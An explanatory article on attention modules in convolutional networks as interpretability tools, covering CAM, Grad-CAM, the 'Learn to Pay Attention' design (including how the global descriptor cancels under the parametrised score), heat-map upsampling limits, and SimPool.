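# Attention modules as interpretability tools for convolutional neural networks

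## What is an attention map in a convolutional network supposed to explain?

A convolutional neural network passes an image through layers of small learned filters to produce a score for each category in its training data. Some of these networks contain an attention module, a trainable part that gives each region of the image a weight. The classifier then uses the weighted average of the regions. An attention map shows these weights as colours on the image grid, and researchers often publish such maps as explanations of what the network did. Whether a map is an explanation depends on how the weights were produced and what the reader takes them to show.

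As of 2026, transformers, a newer design built mainly from attention, have replaced convolutional networks in some uses. Convolutional networks are still used for image and video recognition and medical image analysis.

### One image through a small network

A convolutional network receives a 32-by-32-pixel colour photograph of a cat as three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. The first convolutional layer might have 16 filters, each with a 3-by-3 window of weights for every channel, or 27 weights in total. The network places a filter's window over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and sets the result to zero if it is negative. It then moves the window one pixel and repeats the calculation. This sliding operation is called convolution. Each filter produces a new grid, called a feature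 map, with high values wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. Training determines these patterns by adjusting the weights until the network makes fewer mistakes on labelled images, so nobody designs them by hand.

Sixteen filters produce sixteen feature maps, which become the channels of the next layer's input. Before that layer, a pooling step keeps only the largest value in each 2-by-2 block, which reduces the grid to 16 by 16. Suppose a second convolutional layer and another pooling step reduce the grid to 8 by 8, and a third convolutional layer with 48 filters keeps it at that size. The third layer's output has 64 locations with 48 channels at each. The 48 numbers at location i form a vector called the local feature l_i.

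A local feature's receptive field is the part of the photograph that can influence it. In this network it measures 18 by 18 pixels, and neighbouring receptive fields are offset by only 4 pixels, so they overlap heavily. This affects every heat map below, because when the 8-by-8 grid is stretched over the photograph, each cell covers 16 pixels, but the local feature behind it depends on up to 324.

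To classify the image, the network needs one vector for the whole of it, the global descriptor g. The simplest way to get one is global average pooling, which averages the n = 64 local features channel by channel. (Other networks compute g with further layers.) A linear classifier then holds a weight vector w_t and a bias b_t for each class t, and computes

s_t = w_t · g + b_t

where the dot means: multiply the vectors entry by entry and add up. The score s_t is the logit of class t. A softmax converts logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each and dividing by the total. Logits of 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and −1 for "ship" become about 70.5, 25.9 and 3.5 percent.

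### Heat maps made after training

A post-hoc explanation is a heat map that a separate procedure computes from a finished network. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from the easy case. If a logit were just a weighted sum of pixels, the size of each pixel's weight would tell how much the pixel matters. A deep network is far from a weighted sum, but in the close neighbourhood of one image I_0 a linear function approximates it:

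s_t(I) ≈ w · I + b, with w = ∂s_t/∂I at I_0

Here w is the gradient, the rate at which the logit changes as each pixel value changes. It is computed in one backward pass. Each pixel has three entries in w, one per colour, and the map shows the largest of their absolute values. A small change to a bright pixel would therefore change the logit a lot. The map measures this sensitivity, which can differ from how much the pixel adds to the logit. For example, in a plain weighted sum, a pixel with value zero adds nothing but still appears bright if its weight is large.

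Class activation mapping (CAM), from Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, gets at the addition itself. It works for networks like the small one above, where average pooling leads straight into a linear classifier. Put the definition of g into the formula for the logit and change the order of the sums:

s_t = (1/n) Σ_i (w_t · l_i) + b_t

The term in brackets is the evidence v_i, the score that the classifier would give class t from local feature i alone, leaving out the bias. The CAM map is the grid of these values, enlarged to the size of the image. If an image has four locations with evidence for "cat" of 6, 3, 0 and −1, the average is 2, which is exactly the logit when the bias is zero. To use CAM, Zhou and colleagues had to remove the later layers of existing networks and retrain them, which made them less accurate. On ImageNet,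 a large labelled photo collection, the share of images whose top prediction was wrong rose from 31.2 to 33.4 percent for VGG. For the older AlexNet it rose from 42.6 to 51.1 percent, though adding two convolutional layers recovered most of the lost accuracy.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the restriction. Their method asks how the logit responds to each channel k of a convolutional layer, averages that gradient over all locations, and uses the result in place of the classifier's weight:

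α_k = (1/n) Σ_i ∂s_t/∂l_i[k], and map_i = max(0, Σ_k α_k l_i[k])

Taking the maximum with zero discards locations that count as evidence against the class. On a network that ends in average pooling and a linear layer, Grad-CAM produces the same map as CAM, except for a constant factor and the missing negative values. On any other network it is an approximation, and the values no longer add up to the logit. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve methods of this family on bird photographs by blanking the highest-ranked pixels and measuring how far the network's confidence fell, and Grad-CAM still tied for first.

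### Weights inside the computation

One could delete any of these maps and the network's predictions would stay as they were. An attention module is different, because its weights help to produce the prediction. In place of the plain average, the network computes an attended descriptor

g_a = Σ_i a_i l_i

with positive attention weights a_i that sum to one. Average pooling is the special case in which every a_i equals 1/n. Change the weights and the classifier receives a different vector.

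That is the main reason to hope that an attention map explains more than a post-hoc one. Wan and colleagues rate built-in explanations as generally more faithful to the model than post-hoc ones, but they present this as a tendency, not a measured result, and their examples are models that reason through named concepts or stored image parts. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, however, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that a claim that a method is "inherently interpretable" should be tested by the same standards as a post-hoc method. They use attention as their example because researchers on language models were already disputing whether attention weights explain anything.

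CAM and Grad-CAM draw a separate map for each class. For one photograph of a domed building, Zhou and colleagues' CAM highlighted the round upper part for "dome" and the flat lower part for "palace". An attention map is usually the same whichever class is being explained, because a single set of attention weights feeds all the logits.

Attention of this kind came to images from translation. Earlier translation networks compressed the source sentence into one fixed-length vector, and their output got worse as sentences got longer. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept a vector for every source word. Before writing each new word, their network scored these vectors against its own current state (the query), put the scores through a softmax, and used the results as weights in a sum of the vectors. On English-to-French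 translation, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, rose from 17.82 to 26.75 for networks trained on sentences of up to 50 words. The weights were also readable when plotted. For "European Economic Area", the highest weight was first on "Area" and then moved backwards one word at a time, matching the word order of the French "zone économique européenne". But each source vector carried information about the whole sentence, with an emphasis on its own word, so a high weight never isolated one word. Overlapping receptive fields cause the same problem in images.

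In *Show, Attend and Tell*, Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) applied attention to image locations instead of source words. Their caption generator used a 14-by-14 grid of local features with 512 channels. Its state after each word was the query for the next, so the attention map changed as the caption was generated. To display the map, they upsampled the grid of weights by a factor of 16 and blurred it.

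"Show, Attend and Tell" compares two versions of attention for image captioning. Soft attention passes on the weighted average of all local features, which makes the calculation smooth enough for ordinary gradient training. Hard attention treats the weights as probabilities, draws one location at random, and passes on only that location's feature. A random draw has no usable gradient, so training has to sample locations and reinforce the draws that led to good captions. Neither version was clearly better on the COCO dataset, where hard attention scored higher on BLEU-4 (25.0 against 24.3) and soft attention scored higher on METEOR (23.90 against 23.04). Under hard attention, the skipped locations add nothing to the vector passed on at that step, but they could still influence the caption because the generator's starting state came from the plain average of all local features. This weakens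 the case for treating a hard map as the better explanation.

A translator or caption generator always has a query, which *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (Brauwers and Frasincar, 2022) describes as literally a question, a request for the information the next step needs. An image classifier assigns one label to one image and has no built-in query. *Learn to Pay Attention* (Jetley, Lord and colleagues, 2018) therefore uses the network's own global descriptor as the query, so each local feature's soft attention weight depends on how well it matches a summary of the whole image.

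### Three claims and two standards

Readers can take a heat map over a photograph to support at least three claims, each of which needs its own kind of evidence: that the object is in the highlighted region, that the network took its information from that region, and that the decision depended on what is in it.

Researchers test whether a map shows the object's location by comparing it with boxes or outlines that people have drawn. Zhou and colleagues reached a localisation error of 37.1 percent on ImageNet, counting the best of five guesses, without any boxes in training, compared with 34.2 percent for AlexNet trained with boxes. This is a strong result about location, but it doesn't show which parts of the image the network used, because a network can recognise an object from one part of it. Simonyan and colleagues expected their gradient maps to highlight only part of the object, so they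 used colour segmentation to spread the highlighted area over the rest. This made the map a better guide to the object's location but, if anything, a worse guide to what the network used. The subject of a label and the region the network used can even be entirely separate. For the action "brushing teeth", CAM highlighted the toothbrush and not the person brushing.

Attention weights most directly indicate where the network took its information, since they are the proportions in which local features enter g_a. They don't directly show how the classifier then uses each feature. Brauwers and Frasincar call each weight a direct indication of how important its feature vector is, which conflates how much of a feature enters g_a with what the classifier does with it.

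The natural way to test whether a network's decision depended on a region of an image is to change that region and see whether the output changes. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, did this by covering portions of the image. Selvaraju and colleagues used this occlusion test as their reference and compared heat maps with it on 2,510 images. Grad-CAM's ranking of regions had a correlation of 0.254 with the occlusion ranking, against 0.208 for CAM. They concluded that Grad-CAM was the more faithful method. The higher correlation supports this, but 0.254 is still weak agreement. Some of the mismatch may come from the occlusion test itself, since an image with a blank patch is unlike anything in the network's training data.

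Another experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues clearly shows that a map can locate an object without explaining the network's decision. They imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until the VGG network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell from 0.40 to about 10^−20. The Grad-CAM maps for the two animals still highlighted the animals. Selvaraju and colleagues count this as robustness, which it is for finding animals, but those maps don't explain why the network answered "airliner".

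Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two properties of explanations that are central to this subject. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses, and its Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The network had picked up on gender, since 78 percent of the doctors in the training photographs were men and 93 percent of the nurses were women. Most people would find a map plausible if it highlighted a stethoscope or a uniform, but for this network such a map would have been unfaithful. When the researchers added male nurses and female doctors, keeping the number of images per class the same, accuracy on new images rose from 82 to 90 percent. This is consistent with what the maps showed, although better-balanced data would probably have helped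 regardless.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human approval should not be used to test faithfulness, because a person who likes a map is rating its plausibility. They also expect every explanation to fail on some inputs, since it simplifies the model, so they want faithfulness measured by degree rather than as a yes or no. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure those degrees. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still lists this as an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can change with the task and the model.

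## How is the map computed from local features and a global descriptor?

The module that Jetley and colleagues designed adds a few small operations to an ordinary image classifier and removes the direct connection between the global descriptor g and the final classifier. In the modified network, g only helps to set the attention weights, and the classifier receives the attended descriptor g_a instead.

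### From local features to a prediction

The image passes through every layer before the classifier, and the output of the last of these is the global descriptor g. The module also copies the local features l_1 to l_n from a chosen convolutional layer. A fully connected layer, in which every output depends on every input, would not work because it has no grid for the map. Xu and colleagues took their captioning features from a convolutional layer for the same reason.

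A local feature and g must have the same length to be compared. If the layer has 256 channels and g has 512 entries, a learned linear mapping has to convert one to the size of the other. Jetley and colleagues convert the local features in their general description, but in their experiments they shrank g instead to save parameters, and reused the shrunken g for every layer with the same number of channels. *Conditionally Learn to Pay Attention for Sequential Visual Task* (2019), which adapts the module to tasks with several steps, also converts the global vector.

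A compatibility function then turns each pair of vectors into a score c_i, and a softmax over the n locations turns the scores into weights:

a_i = e^(c_i) / Σ_j e^(c_j)

The weighted average of the local features, g_a, then takes the place of g in the logit:

s_t = w_t · g_a + b_t

Removing the direct connection from g to the classifier matters more for interpretation than any of these formulas. If the classifier also received g, training might produce a network that classified from g and left the attention weights at arbitrary values, so the map would not explain the classification. Without that connection, everything the classifier receives has passed through the weighted average, and g affects the result only through the weights. In a VGG network with one module at layer 13, for instance, the layers between 13 and the classifier only compute the query, g.

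### Two compatibility functions

The simpler way to score a location is the dot product:

c_i = l_i · g = |l_i| |g| cos θ_i

Here |l_i| and |g| are the lengths of the two vectors and θ_i is the angle between them. Since |g| is the same at every location, the ranking of locations depends on how closely each local feature's direction matches that of g and how strongly the feature's channels are active.

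An example with two channels and four locations shows both effects. Let g = (1, 1).

| Location | l_i | c_i | e^(c_i) | a_i | a_i l_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.61 | (1.22, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.22 | (0, 0.22) |
| 3 | (0.4, −0.4) | 0 | 1 | 0.08 | (0.03, −0.03) |
| 4 | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.08 | (0, 0) |

The exponentials sum to 12.11, and dividing each by this total gives the weights. Summing the last column gives g_a ≈ (1.25, 0.19), whereas plain averaging would give (0.6, 0.15). A negative entry like −0.4 can occur when the module reads the features before the network sets negative values to zero.

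The features at locations 1 and 2 are both at 45 degrees to g, so their scores differ only because of activation strength. Locations 3 and 4 both score zero, but the channels at location 3 are active and its feature is at a right angle to g, while location 4 has no activity. An attention map would show both in the same colour.

The example also shows that g_a differs from g. Ignoring biases, classes with weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) would both get a logit of 1 from g. With g_a, they get 1.25 and 0.19, so the first class now scores clearly higher.

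The other compatibility function, which Jetley and colleagues call parametrised, has a learned vector u:

c_i = u · (l_i + g)

Jetley and colleagues adapted their score from the ones used in translation and captioning. Xu and colleagues computed each score with a small multilayer network that took the local feature and the caption generator's state as inputs. Jetley and colleagues add the local feature to the global descriptor, rather than joining them end to end, and then take a single weighted sum of the result. They argue that the layers before the module can adjust to make up for the difference between adding and joining.

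With u = (1, 0), the four scores become 3, 1, 1.4 and 1, and the weights become about 0.68, 0.09, 0.14 and 0.09. Location 3 now outranks location 2 because this u gives zero weight to the second channel, which contains all of location 2's activity. After training, u is fixed, whereas the g in a dot product changes from image to image. Jetley and colleagues suggest that u learns something like a general concept of "objectness", the features that any of the dataset's categories might have. They also found that swapping in another image's g changed the dot-product maps but not the parametrised ones.

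Each attention layer has its own u. Wang, in *Reproduce ICLR18 paper "Learn to Pay Attention"*, tried sharing one u across three layers of a VGG network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in 100 categories. Over three runs each, the error rate was 26.6 to 27.6 percent with a shared vector and 25.2 to 25.9 percent with separate ones. Those runs used sigmoid gates instead of the softmax, so they support the original choice of separate vectors only indirectly. The result is plausible, though, because channel 5 of one layer has no particular relation to channel 5 of another.

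### Where the module sits

Comparing l_i with g raises the same problem, because the dot product is only informative if a channel stands for roughly the same thing in both vectors. Early layers detect edges and textures, while g describes objects. Jetley and colleagues therefore expected attention to help most fairly late in the network, where the features are already "mature". Even there, training has to reshape the filters, because their output now goes directly to a linear classifier instead of through several more layers.

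Late layers have coarse grids, though. Post-hoc maps face the same trade-off. The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) attributes fine detail to shallow layers and class evidence to deeper ones. For a standard 224-by-224-pixel image, the last convolutional layer typically has a grid of only 7 by 7 or 14 by 14, according to *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026). A shallower layer might offer 56 by 56, but standard methods produce noisier maps from it that separate the classes less well.

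Jetley and colleagues eased this conflict by postponing the pooling. They modified VGG by adding two convolutional layers after the existing ones and moving the original network's first two pooling steps after these additions. The resulting network has 15 convolutional and 2 fully connected layers. The module takes local features from layers 7, 10 and 13, each just before a pooling step, and the fully connected layer 16 outputs g. The review *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis*, by Salahuddin, Woodruff and colleagues (2021), describes g as the output of the final convolutional layer, which does not fit this network.

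Without the two early pooling steps, the grids at layers 7, 10 and 13 measure 32 by 32, 16 by 16 and 8 by 8 for a 32-by-32 image. In a standard VGG, they would measure 8 by 8, 4 by 4 and 2 by 2. A reader could learn little more from a 2-by-2 attention map than which quarter of the image had the most weight.

They also modified a 164-layer ResNet, a network in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. It has four levels, with 16, 64, 128 and 256 channels, and normally ends by averaging the last level's output over all locations. They replaced that average with extra convolution and max-pooling steps to obtain g, and placed attention at the outputs of the last one or two levels. If they had kept the average, g would have been the mean of the same features it was used to rank at the last level.

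With attention at several layers, each layer s has its own weights, which sum to one, and its own attended descriptor g_a^s. The versions of the VGG network with attention at the last one, two or three of the chosen layers go by the names VGG-att, VGG-att2 and VGG-att3. Jetley and colleagues tried two ways of combining the descriptors. One is to join them end to end into a single long vector for one linear classifier, which makes the logit a sum over layers:

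s_t = Σ_s w_t^s · g_a^s + b_t

The alternative is to give every layer its own classifier and average their probabilities. If the classifier on layer 10 gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and the one on layer 13 gives it 0.5, the average is 0.7. Unless otherwise stated, the reported results use the joined vector and the parametrised score.

How the layers are combined affects how to read the maps. Under averaging, every layer's classifier counts equally toward the final probability. A classifier on the joined vector can give large weights to one layer and almost none to another, yet the second layer's attention map will look just as definite. The maps can also differ a lot between layers. For a climbing scene, the lowest layer of the three-layer network appeared to highlight the rocky surroundings, the middle layer the harness and equipment, and the highest layer the central object. The network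 does not single out one of these maps, so anyone who publishes only one as "the" attention map has made that selection themselves.

### Training from image labels

The network learns from images and their category labels, and nobody marks where the object is. Training adjusts the filters, the mappings, u and the classifier together to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is −log of the probability given to the correct class. The scores can learn from this because they affect the logit. With v_i = w_t · l_i as the evidence at location i, the rate at which the logit changes with a score is

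∂s_t/∂c_i = a_i (v_i − Σ_j a_j v_j)

This is positive when location i has more evidence for class t than the current weighted average. Suppose the correct class in the four-location example has the weight vector (1, 0). The evidence is then 2, 0, 0.4 and 0, with a weighted average of 1.25, and the four derivatives are about 0.46, −0.28, −0.07 and −0.10. To increase this logit, training would raise the score of location 1 and lower the other three. (The full loss also includes pressure to lower the logits of the wrong classes, which works through the same formula with the sign reversed.)

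This rule contains no term for objects. Jetley and colleagues intend the score to be high if and only if a patch contains part of the image's dominant category, but the loss rewards high scores wherever the features help predict the correct label. A patch of sky could get a high weight if sky reliably accompanies the label "airplane". The design therefore doesn't guarantee that the maps highlight objects, and this has to be measured in each trained network.

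"Image labels only" also needs a qualification for one of their datasets, CUB-200-2011, which contains photographs of 200 bird species. Before training, they cropped these photographs to boxes that people had drawn around the birds, which removed much of the background even though the loss contained no location information. Because there were only 5,994 training images, they also started from the weights of a network trained on CIFAR-100.

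For the other datasets they trained the VGG networks from scratch for 300 passes through the data, which took one to two days on a single graphics card. The training procedure seems sensitive to implementation. Shugliashvili, Soselia and colleagues (2018), in *Reproduction Report on "Learn To Pay Attention"*, rebuilt the module in different software and found that training did not converge at the published learning rates (the step sizes for adjusting the weights). They had to start at 0.01 instead of 1 on the CIFAR datasets, and at 0.0025 instead of 0.1 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. With these changes, their error rates were within 1.2 percentage points of the originals on CIFAR and slightly below the original on SVHN. The classification results are thus reproducible, but they did not check whether the attention maps also matched the originals.

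### From a grid of weights to a heat map

To lay the weights over a photograph, software has to enlarge the grid. Suppose the four locations of the example form a 2-by-2 grid over a 32-by-32-pixel image, with weights of 0.61 and 0.22 in the top row and 0.08 and 0.08 below. Nearest-neighbour enlargement copies each weight to all the pixels of its cell, which gives four flat squares of 16 by 16 pixels. Bilinear enlargement places each weight at the centre of its cell and blends between the centres. At a fraction r of the way from the top left centre to the top right one, the value is

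(1 − r) × 0.61 + r × 0.22

Halfway across, this comes to about 0.42, and in the middle of the image the four weights average to 0.25. The result is a smooth glow that fades away from the top left, although the network computed only the four weights and values such as 0.42 come from blending them.

A smoothly enlarged map can easily look more precise than it is. In *Winsor-CAM*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2025) enlarged the same small Grad-CAM grid for a bald eagle with smooth and with nearest-neighbour interpolation, and the distortion and noise were more noticeable in the nearest-neighbour version. That version is uglier, but the reader can see how big the grid's cells are.

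In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) worked out how cell size affects the localisation of small objects. An object that covers a fraction ρ of the image occupies about ρN cells of an N-cell grid. After bilinear enlargement, the brightest point of the map always falls on the centre of a cell, so a small object that lies between centres cannot contain it, however good the weights are. The object has to span two cells in each direction, or about four in all, to be sure of containing a centre. Four cells are 8 percent of the image on a 7-by-7 grid and 1.6 percent on a 16-by-16 grid.

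They tested this by adding a finer layer to the map, using brain scans with small tumours and ordinary photographs with larger objects. The finer layer stopped helping once objects occupied somewhere between 3.3 and 4.5 cells of the coarse grid, close to the prediction. Their maps were post-hoc, but the argument depends only on the grid and the enlargement, so it should hold for attention maps too. Even a correctly placed blob is too coarse for some purposes. Domeniconi and colleagues give the example of a dermatologist who needs to judge the irregular border of a mole but gets a map that highlights the general area.

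The colour scale can also hide information. To outline objects, Jetley and colleagues multiplied their maps from the last two layers location by location, took the square root, and rescaled the result so that the lowest value became 0 and the highest 1. The same rescaling would turn the example's weights into 1, 0.27, 0 and 0. It would turn weights of 0.26, 0.25, 0.245 and 0.245, which give nearly a plain average, into 1, 0.33, 0 and 0. The two heat maps would look almost identical, even though attention changes the descriptor a lot in the first case and hardly at all in the second. A colour bar showing the original weights would prevent this confusion.

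As in the small network with the cat photograph, each weight depends on pixels well outside its cell. With 3-by-3 filters throughout, the receptive fields at layers 7, 10 and 13 of the modified VGG are 15, 28 and 54 pixels across. The map from layer 7 looks sharp because it has one weight per pixel of a 32-by-32 image, but the local feature behind each weight can depend on 225 pixels. At layer 13, the receptive field is wider than the whole image. Each weight also depends on every part of the image through g and the sum in the softmax.

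Researchers have studied this problem most closely in prototype networks. These networks classify an image by comparing its local features with stored examples of object parts, and they display the matches as enlarged maps. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) criticises the usual enlargement method for ignoring the receptive field. Of the networks evaluated, VGG19 had the smallest average receptive field, at about 70 percent of the image.

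Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) showed in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* that pixels outside a highlighted region can strongly affect the match inside it. They drew a box around the highlighted region of a bird photograph and altered only the pixels outside the box, choosing the changes that would weaken the match most. In one example the match inside the box dropped by 75 percent, and in another the highlighted region moved to a different place. Because the changes were adversarial, these results don't show how large the effect usually is. Attention maps drawn from a late layer share the cause of this misalignment, because they also display a score computed from a wide receptive field on a small cell.

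The full receptive field somewhat overstates the problem, because pixels near its centre usually have far more influence than pixels at its edge. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) builds on earlier measurements in which this influence fell off roughly like a two-dimensional bell curve. Its method, Gaussian upsampling, draws each cell as a bell curve over the pixels instead of blending neighbouring cells. The method is not meant to increase the resolution, and the width of each curve reflects how wide an area of the image influences the cell.

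## Does the global descriptor really steer the map?

Both scoring formulas in the module contain the global descriptor g, which Jetley and colleagues present as the query. If g does act as a query, replacing it with another image's descriptor should change the attention map, even when the local features stay the same. They tried this replacement in an appendix.

### Swapping the query

For each object category, they picked one query image with a single object in the centre and a few target images with the same kind of object in other poses and more cluttered scenes. First they ran each target image through the network normally and recorded the attention map at layer 10. Then they kept the target's local features, replaced its g with the one from the query image, and computed the map again.

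With the dot product, the weights rose at locations on or near the kind of object in the query image. With the parametrised score, changing g had little effect on the map, though the maps still highlighted objects consistently. Jetley and colleagues attributed this small effect to the values in g, which were often a couple of orders of magnitude smaller than those in the local features.

The experiment used only a handful of pictures and reported no summary statistics. The two networks differed in their number of attention layers (two versus three) as well as in the formula. Because the query and target images always showed the same category, the experiment doesn't test whether g can shift attention from one object to another. A harder test would have combined a photograph of a dog and a cat first with the g of a dog portrait and then with the g of a cat portrait. More pictures are unnecessary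 for the parametrised score, though, because the result follows from the formula.

### Why g cancels out

Multiplying out the parametrised score gives

c_i = u · (l_i + g) = u · l_i + u · g

The second term is the same number at every location. In the softmax it becomes a common factor above and below the line:

a_i = e^(u·l_i) e^(u·g) / Σ_j e^(u·l_j) e^(u·g) = e^(u·l_i) / Σ_j e^(u·l_j)

So g cancels exactly and has no effect on the weights. In the four-location example with u = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1), the scores were 3, 1, 1.4 and 1. Changing g to (−5, 7) makes them −3, −5, −4.6 and −5, but the weights are still 0.68, 0.09, 0.14 and 0.09. With the dot product, by contrast, changing g from (1, 1) to (0, 2) raises the weight of location 2 from 0.22 to 0.75 and lowers that of location 1 from 0.61 to 0.10.

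The size of g therefore cannot explain the result, since a g a thousand times larger than the local features would cancel just as completely. The small values are more likely a consequence of the cancellation. Training adjusts a layer only if its output affects the loss, and here g affects neither the classifier's input nor the attention weights. The training rule from the previous section implies the same, because the derivatives of the logit with respect to the scores always sum to zero. Raising all the scores by the same amount, which is all g can do, leaves the logit unchanged.

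In the modified VGG, the two added convolutional layers and the fully connected layer 16 exist only to produce g. With the parametrised score, these layers get no gradient from the loss and stay essentially random. They change only through weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. At the published CIFAR settings, and ignoring momentum, each early step multiplies these weights by 0.9995. After 25 passes through the data, or about 9,800 steps, they are below 1 percent of their original size.

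That fits the remark about small global features, at least in direction. But by the same calculation, each weight would shrink more than ten-thousandfold over all 300 passes, which is much more than the reported gap. Something else, perhaps the handling of biases or normalisation layers, probably kept g from vanishing.

### What a nonlinearity would change

Jetley and colleagues' choice to add the two vectors instead of joining them is harmless here. A linear score on the joined vector would be u_1 · l_i + u_2 · g, and the second term would cancel in the same way. What matters is the nonlinear function that they left out of the translation formula. In the notation used here, the score of Bahdanau and colleagues is

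c_i = u · tanh(W g + U l_i)

where W and U are learned matrices and tanh squeezes each channel into the range from −1 to 1. Since g is now inside the tanh, no separate term is left to cancel.

Two locations are enough to show the effect. Take l_1 = (2, 0), l_2 = (0, 1) and u = (1, 1), and let W and U leave the vectors unchanged. With g = (0, 0), the scores are 0.96 and 0.76, so location 1 gets the larger weight, 0.55 against 0.45. With g = (3, 0), the scores are 1.00 and 1.76, and location 2 gets the larger weight, 0.68 against 0.32. The large first entry of g pushes the first channel close to its maximum at both locations, so the difference in scores comes almost entirely from the second channel, where location 2 is higher. Without the tanh, the same change in g would raise the scores from 2 and 1 to 5 and 4, and the weights would not change. The nonlinearity makes it possible for g to matter,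 but training could still produce a network that makes little use of it.

The cancellation also depends on the softmax. With sigmoid gates, as in Wang's reproduction, the term u · g raises or lowers all the gates together. The global descriptor can then make the whole map brighter or darker, but it can't change the ranking of locations.

### Two maps with different meanings

A parametrised map shows where the local features resemble a fixed pattern u, which the network learned from the whole training set. The rest of the image can still affect a weight through the receptive field and the softmax sum, but the weight is not computed from a summary of the image. This fits Jetley and colleagues' idea of u as a general "objectness", which they say carries over to new images as long as the categories resemble those in training. The map therefore need not single out the object the network recognised.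 In a picture of a horse beside a car, both could be highlighted whatever the label, if the features of both resemble u.

A dot-product map does show a match with something computed from this image. Even so, "summary of the image" is a generous description of g. Because g never reaches the classifier, training shapes it only through its effect on the weights:

∂s_t/∂g = Σ_i a_i (v_i − Σ_j a_j v_j) l_i

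For the correct class, this moves g towards the local features with more evidence than the weighted average and away from those with less. The resulting vector is good at picking out useful locations, but it may not describe the image as a whole.

Most of the results in *Learn to Pay Attention* come from networks that use the parametrised score, in which g has no influence. That score had a lower error rate than the dot product in five of the six direct comparisons. With attention at two layers and a joined vector, its error rate was 5.23 percent on CIFAR-10 and 23.19 percent on CIFAR-100, compared with 5.86 and 23.91 percent for the dot product and 7.77 and 30.62 percent for an unmodified VGG. Matching against a global descriptor therefore cannot explain why the parametrised networks improve on VGG. The weighting by u and the finer grids are better candidates.

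### SimPool and the average as query

A later design uses the simplest possible global descriptor and makes sure that it cannot cancel. Psomas, Kakogeorgiou and colleagues (2023), in *Keep It SimPool*, replace the average pooling at the end of a network with an attention step that works on both convolutional networks and transformers. The query starts from the plain average of the local features:

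g = (1/n) Σ_i l_i

The module then normalises each local feature, so that its channels have mean zero and a standard spread. This largely removes the differences in activation strength that affect the scores in Jetley and colleagues' dot product. With l′_i as the normalised feature and d as the number of channels, the score is

c_i = (W_K l′_i) · (W_Q g) / √d

The learned matrices W_Q and W_K let the network compare the vectors in a different space from the one it uses for classification. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with the number of channels, and a softmax is then applied to them, as before. Because g multiplies the local features, a change in g affects the score at each location differently.

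The last step is a generalised mean. The module shifts the normalised features so that none of their values is negative, which gives x_i, and computes for each channel k

g_a[k] = (Σ_i a_i x_i[k]^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 1 this is the usual weighted average, and as γ grows it approaches the maximum. Psomas and colleagues set γ to 2 for convolutional networks. Two equally weighted locations with values 0 and 4 then give 2.83 instead of 2, so pooling preserves more of a strong response at a few locations. However, the logit is no longer a sum of one term per location, so attention weight times evidence no longer explains it exactly.

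They use the average as the query because attention works by similarity, so the query should be as similar as possible to the local features overall. The average is the unique vector with the smallest total squared distance to them. They expect the foreground to have high similarity to the average and the background to have low similarity, but this doesn't follow. Suppose that three background locations have the feature (0, 1) and one object location has (1, 0). The average is (0.25, 0.75), and a plain dot product scores the background at 0.75 and the object at 0.25. After the softmax, the object gets a weight of 0.17, which is less than the 0.25 it would have under average pooling. The learned matrices can correct this, for example by ignoring the second channel, but then the model finds the object partly through a fixed learned preference, much like u.

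One SimPool ablation gives a rough idea of how much the image-specific query adds. For a ResNet-18 trained on a fifth of ImageNet, accuracy was 55.0 percent with average pooling, 56.3 percent with a learned query shared by all images, and 57.1 percent with SimPool. So about 1.3 of the 2.1 points gained did not require a global descriptor. The differences are small and reported without error bars, but they suggest that g helps a little and that most of the gain comes from weighting locations at all.

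### Accuracy and localisation with SimPool

On full ImageNet, the gains for convolutional networks were modest and consistent:

| Network | Training | Average pooling | SimPool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 100 passes | 77.4% | 78.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 200 passes | 78.1% | 78.7% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 100 passes | 81.1% | 81.7% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 300 passes | 83.1% | 83.5% |

The gains were larger when the networks trained without labels and only a linear classifier on top learned the categories. ResNet-50 rose from 63.0 to 64.4 percent, and ConvNeXt-S, a more recent convolutional design, rose from 68.2 to 72.2 percent.

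Size alone is unlikely to explain SimPool's gain. Its two matrices raise ResNet-50 from 25.6 to 33.9 million parameters, but two rival attention methods brought the same network to more than 70 million and scored 77.3 percent, slightly below average pooling.

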